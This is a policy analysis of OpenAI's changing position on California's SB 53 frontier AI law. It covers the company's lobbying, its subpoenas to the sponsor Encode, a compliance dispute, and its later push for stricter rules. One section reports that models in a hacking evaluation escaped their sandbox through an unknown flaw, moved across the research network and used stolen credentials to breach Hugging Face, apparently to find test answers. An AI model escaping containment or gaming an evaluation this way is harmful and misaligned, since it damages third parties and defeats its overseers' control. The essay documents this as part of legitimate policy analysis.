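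This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's request led to the clause. "Compliance pathway" is an ordinary regulatory phrase, and the clause leaves out both routes Lehane proposed. The idea of using federal work also predated his letter. The June report by Newsom's expert group had suggested that states could draw on federal AI institutions to evaluate risks, and the July text already directed the Attorney General to consider federal and international thresholds when updating the bill's definitions.

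Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet. A spokesperson said they were "unable to answer" the outlet's questions about who had made individual edits and why.

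## Whether OpenAI supported the law: its conduct before and after

OpenAI's statement of September 2025 has two plausible readings. The company may have decided it could live with SB 53 and said so politely, or it may have welcomed the law because it hoped federal rules would soon replace it. Both could be true, but they would lead to different conduct. If OpenAI had accepted the law, it would comply and might even help improve it. If it was waiting for a replacement, it would keep asking the federal government to regulate AI instead, and would resist states that wanted to go further.

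### Lobbying before the signing

Press reports disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the company among the bill's opponents, and GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counts it among the "most vocal" of them. But the analysis prepared by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its hearing on 11 September 2025 does not list OpenAI among the bill's supporters, its opponents or the groups that would oppose it unless it was amended. The staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest amendments, but the analysis lists no position for OpenAI that could be outdated.

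OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote in October 2025, "We did not oppose SB53", and said the company had only "provided comments for harmonization with other standards". This fits the Assembly's list, so OpenAI apparently never registered as an opponent. However, its comments included Lehane's August letter, which GovTech cites as evidence of opposition, and the company asked for a change that would have made the law nearly irrelevant to it.

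Later reports are less reliable on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives the correct year and writes that the company lobbied against SB 53, but cites only its public appeal to Newsom in August 2025 as evidence.

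OpenAI also lobbied in private. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, published in May 2026, reported that California and New York had passed their laws after "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists", and that the laws largely reflected what the company wanted. Lehane told Politico that the company had been particularly successful working through the two governors. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that his decisions on AI "are not engineered by any one stakeholder". Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that sponsored SB 53, had told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, so OpenAI could have influenced them through that office. But nobody has publicly identified an amendment that OpenAI obtained, and lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence.

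Around the time of the signing, Lehane made a similar claim in a LinkedIn post, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. "We worked to improve SB 53," he wrote, adding that the final version had a clearer path to harmonizing California's standards with federal ones. He said OpenAI supported "a single federal approach", perhaps built around CAISI, "rather than a patchwork of state laws". This is the best early evidence that OpenAI hoped federal rules would replace the law, because Lehane described SB 53's path to harmonization and the end of separate state rules as parts of the same policy.

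### The subpoenas

Encode has accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it while the legislature was still debating the bill. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner in August 2025. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. OpenAI issued both subpoenas in Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin held back the details until Newsom had signed the bill, then wrote on 10 October that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

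Kwon responded by publishing the list of documents OpenAI had requested. The seventh request was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". It mentioned Musk only as one subject the documents might concern. Calvin was therefore right that the request went beyond Musk's involvement, which OpenAI could have asked about alone.

Kwon described the subpoena as a routine step after Encode had inserted itself into the case. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He reasonably called the word "all" standard language that lawyers on each side then negotiate down. But he also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's efforts on "both this lawsuit and SB53", so the company was evidently interested in the campaign for the bill. Calvin said that Musk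 did not fund Encode. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to its objection.

It is harder to show that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog group that supported SB 53, but Kwon pointed out that the subpoena to its founder, Tyler Johnston, did not mention the bill. OpenAI used it to ask about funding and the company's restructuring, which suggests that the company was more worried about the restructuring than about SB 53. Even so, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that there were many ways to engage productively on a bill like SB 53.

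OpenAI would have had little reason to demand the sponsor's correspondence about SB 53 if it had been comfortable with the bill, though the dispute doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to defeat it.

### Complying with the law

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, called for. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, the week after the model's release. Altman said that the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research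 or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing, and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Calvin read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

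The Midas Project had a grievance against OpenAI, but it based its argument on the company's published commitments. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Its defense therefore depends on how it interprets an unclear rule and judges an ability it can't measure directly.

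The Act gives developers a simpler way to deal with an unclear framework: they can change it, as long as they publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The Act also excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but according to the Assembly committee's summary, that exception applies to the ban on misleading statements, so it would not obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is unclear whether the office opened one, and the allegation remains unproven.

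On 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices met SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Anthropic had released its own compliance framework before the law took effect. OpenAI may still have complied during those months, because its Preparedness Framework was already public. That depends on whether the older document covered all ten subjects that SB 53 requires, including the risks of using models inside the company.

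The new document also weakens one of Lehane's arguments. In August 2025 he warned that California would duplicate European requirements, but OpenAI addressed both sets of requirements in one framework even though California had not recognized the European code.

OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider safety policy, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This may make some of its promises harder to enforce. California can penalize a large developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI could now argue that only the Governance Framework counts as one. Anthropic made the same division and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The law prohibits both companies from making misleading statements in either kind of document about how they manage catastrophic risk.

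### From matching laws to stronger ones

OpenAI began to support stricter state rules in May 2026, when it endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that required independent audits. California had dropped its audit requirement the year before. Calvin told Politico he was pleasantly surprised, because he would have expected the company to push for a version without audits. He called its earlier approach "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought its endorsement of the Illinois bill looked more like a deliberate reset.

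On 15 July Lehane praised California, New York and Illinois for what he called reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws that together form a de facto national standard. He said the laws should all include published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. But he warned against "mission creep", arguing that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts could do better. Kwon had made much the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024. Unlike in 2024, OpenAI wanted states to require audits, as long as they left the testing of the most advanced models to the federal government.

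Less than a week later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to get into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

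SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this serious failure of containment to the state, because it did not meet the law's definitions of an incident. The loss of control had not killed or injured anyone. The deception category requires a model to have used deception against its developer, and OpenAI's account describes the exploitation of a software flaw. The law does exclude some evaluations, but only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion did not apply, although KQED reported that it did.

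On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close part of that gap. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Engadget, it said the law should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which nearly describes the Hugging Face break-in. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing a developer's internal controls.

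The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. He found the company's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given its conduct in 2025.

OpenAI repeated that claim on 9 September. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) says the company "has supported" SB 53, along with the New York and Illinois laws. This is accurate about OpenAI's position in 2026 but misleading about 2025, because the company did not endorse the bill before Newsom signed it.

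Lehane also endorsed four more California bills that day:

- SB 813, which sets up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, which sets registration and independence rules for AI auditors;
- SB 1119, which requires safeguards, including independent audits, for children who use companion chatbots;
- AB 1864, which requires companies that synthesize genes to screen orders under federal standards.

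All four bills had already passed the legislature and were headed to Newsom, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether he signed them. As Lehane described them, SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly regulate assessors and auditors, and AB 1864 regulates gene synthesis companies. SB 1119 would probably affect OpenAI most directly. The endorsements also mattered as a statement of policy, since Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills. He now wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place", and that states should keep raising the bar until Congress acted.

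### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI's explanation is that the risks had become clearer. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some of the California bills because of "the recent jump in capabilities". The August post also cited recent incidents, according to *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The company's other actions give this explanation some support. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. It also slowed work on its Astra model over cybersecurity risks. A company interested only in its image could have chosen something less disruptive than these delays.

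But new evidence of risk can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits two months before it disclosed the break-in. Lehane gave Politico a more practical reason in May, saying that large Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI could try to get those states to copy one another. That reason explains its support for matching laws well, but not its later request for a monitoring rule that no state had yet adopted.

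Reputation probably mattered too. Lehane told Politico that a government role "gives confidence to the public", and Politico reported that he hoped strong rules could help reverse growing opposition to AI. After the break-in, OpenAI had an obvious reason to show that it took the problem seriously. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks. Lehane later described what OpenAI had sought in California as "prompt written notice to affected parties". With such notice, Hugging Face would have learned what had happened, but the state and the public might not have.

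Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from competition by raising costs for smaller developers. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The burden on small companies would depend on how the rules were drafted, since SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers, and Lehane wanted federal requirements to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Kimura's argument is stronger when applied to OpenAI's large rivals, because OpenAI has paid for its safeguards and would benefit if the law made Google, Meta and xAI pay for them too.

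That motive doesn't make the rule a bad one. A safety-minded company would also want its rivals bound by it, because it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Kimura thought the rules might both favor OpenAI and be necessary.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI's change of position was not wholehearted. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened New York's law, mainly by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. If Calvin is right, OpenAI was using SB 53 to weaken another state's law a few months before it wrote that harmonization did not mean freezing requirements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also helped fund a super PAC network that spent over $1 million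 against the New York bill's lead sponsor in a race for Congress, though his donations are not the same as company policy.

### A federal minimum or a replacement

California does not seem to have adopted OpenAI's amendment. The Next Web reported on 24 August that the legislature was in the final days of its session and that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Lehane's September post lists bills that passed but no amendment to SB 53, which he would presumably have mentioned if it had passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, still treats SB 53 as a law California is implementing.

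Federal law does not appear to have displaced SB 53. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from acting alone, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress was still deadlocked in August. Lehane had praised parts of a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and in September he urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He had recently told the Guardian that he expected a national law in early 2027, after a new Congress took office.

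OpenAI now says such a law should be mandatory, which is a real change from March 2025, when it offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption. In his posts of July and September 2026, Lehane did not ask for preemption or say whether a state could keep stricter rules once Congress had acted.

The July post suggests that OpenAI would prefer that states not be allowed to exceed a federal minimum. Lehane wrote of "a single national frontier safety regime", which would not be possible if California could set stricter rules, and invited states to keep experimenting in areas "beyond frontier safety", such as youth protection and AI education. But he also wrote that state and federal efforts should reinforce one another and that state laws "will not all be identical". In September he described the states' common safeguards as a "baseline" that Congress could codify, a word that normally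 leaves room for stricter rules. However, his encouragement to states to go further applies only "until Congress acts".
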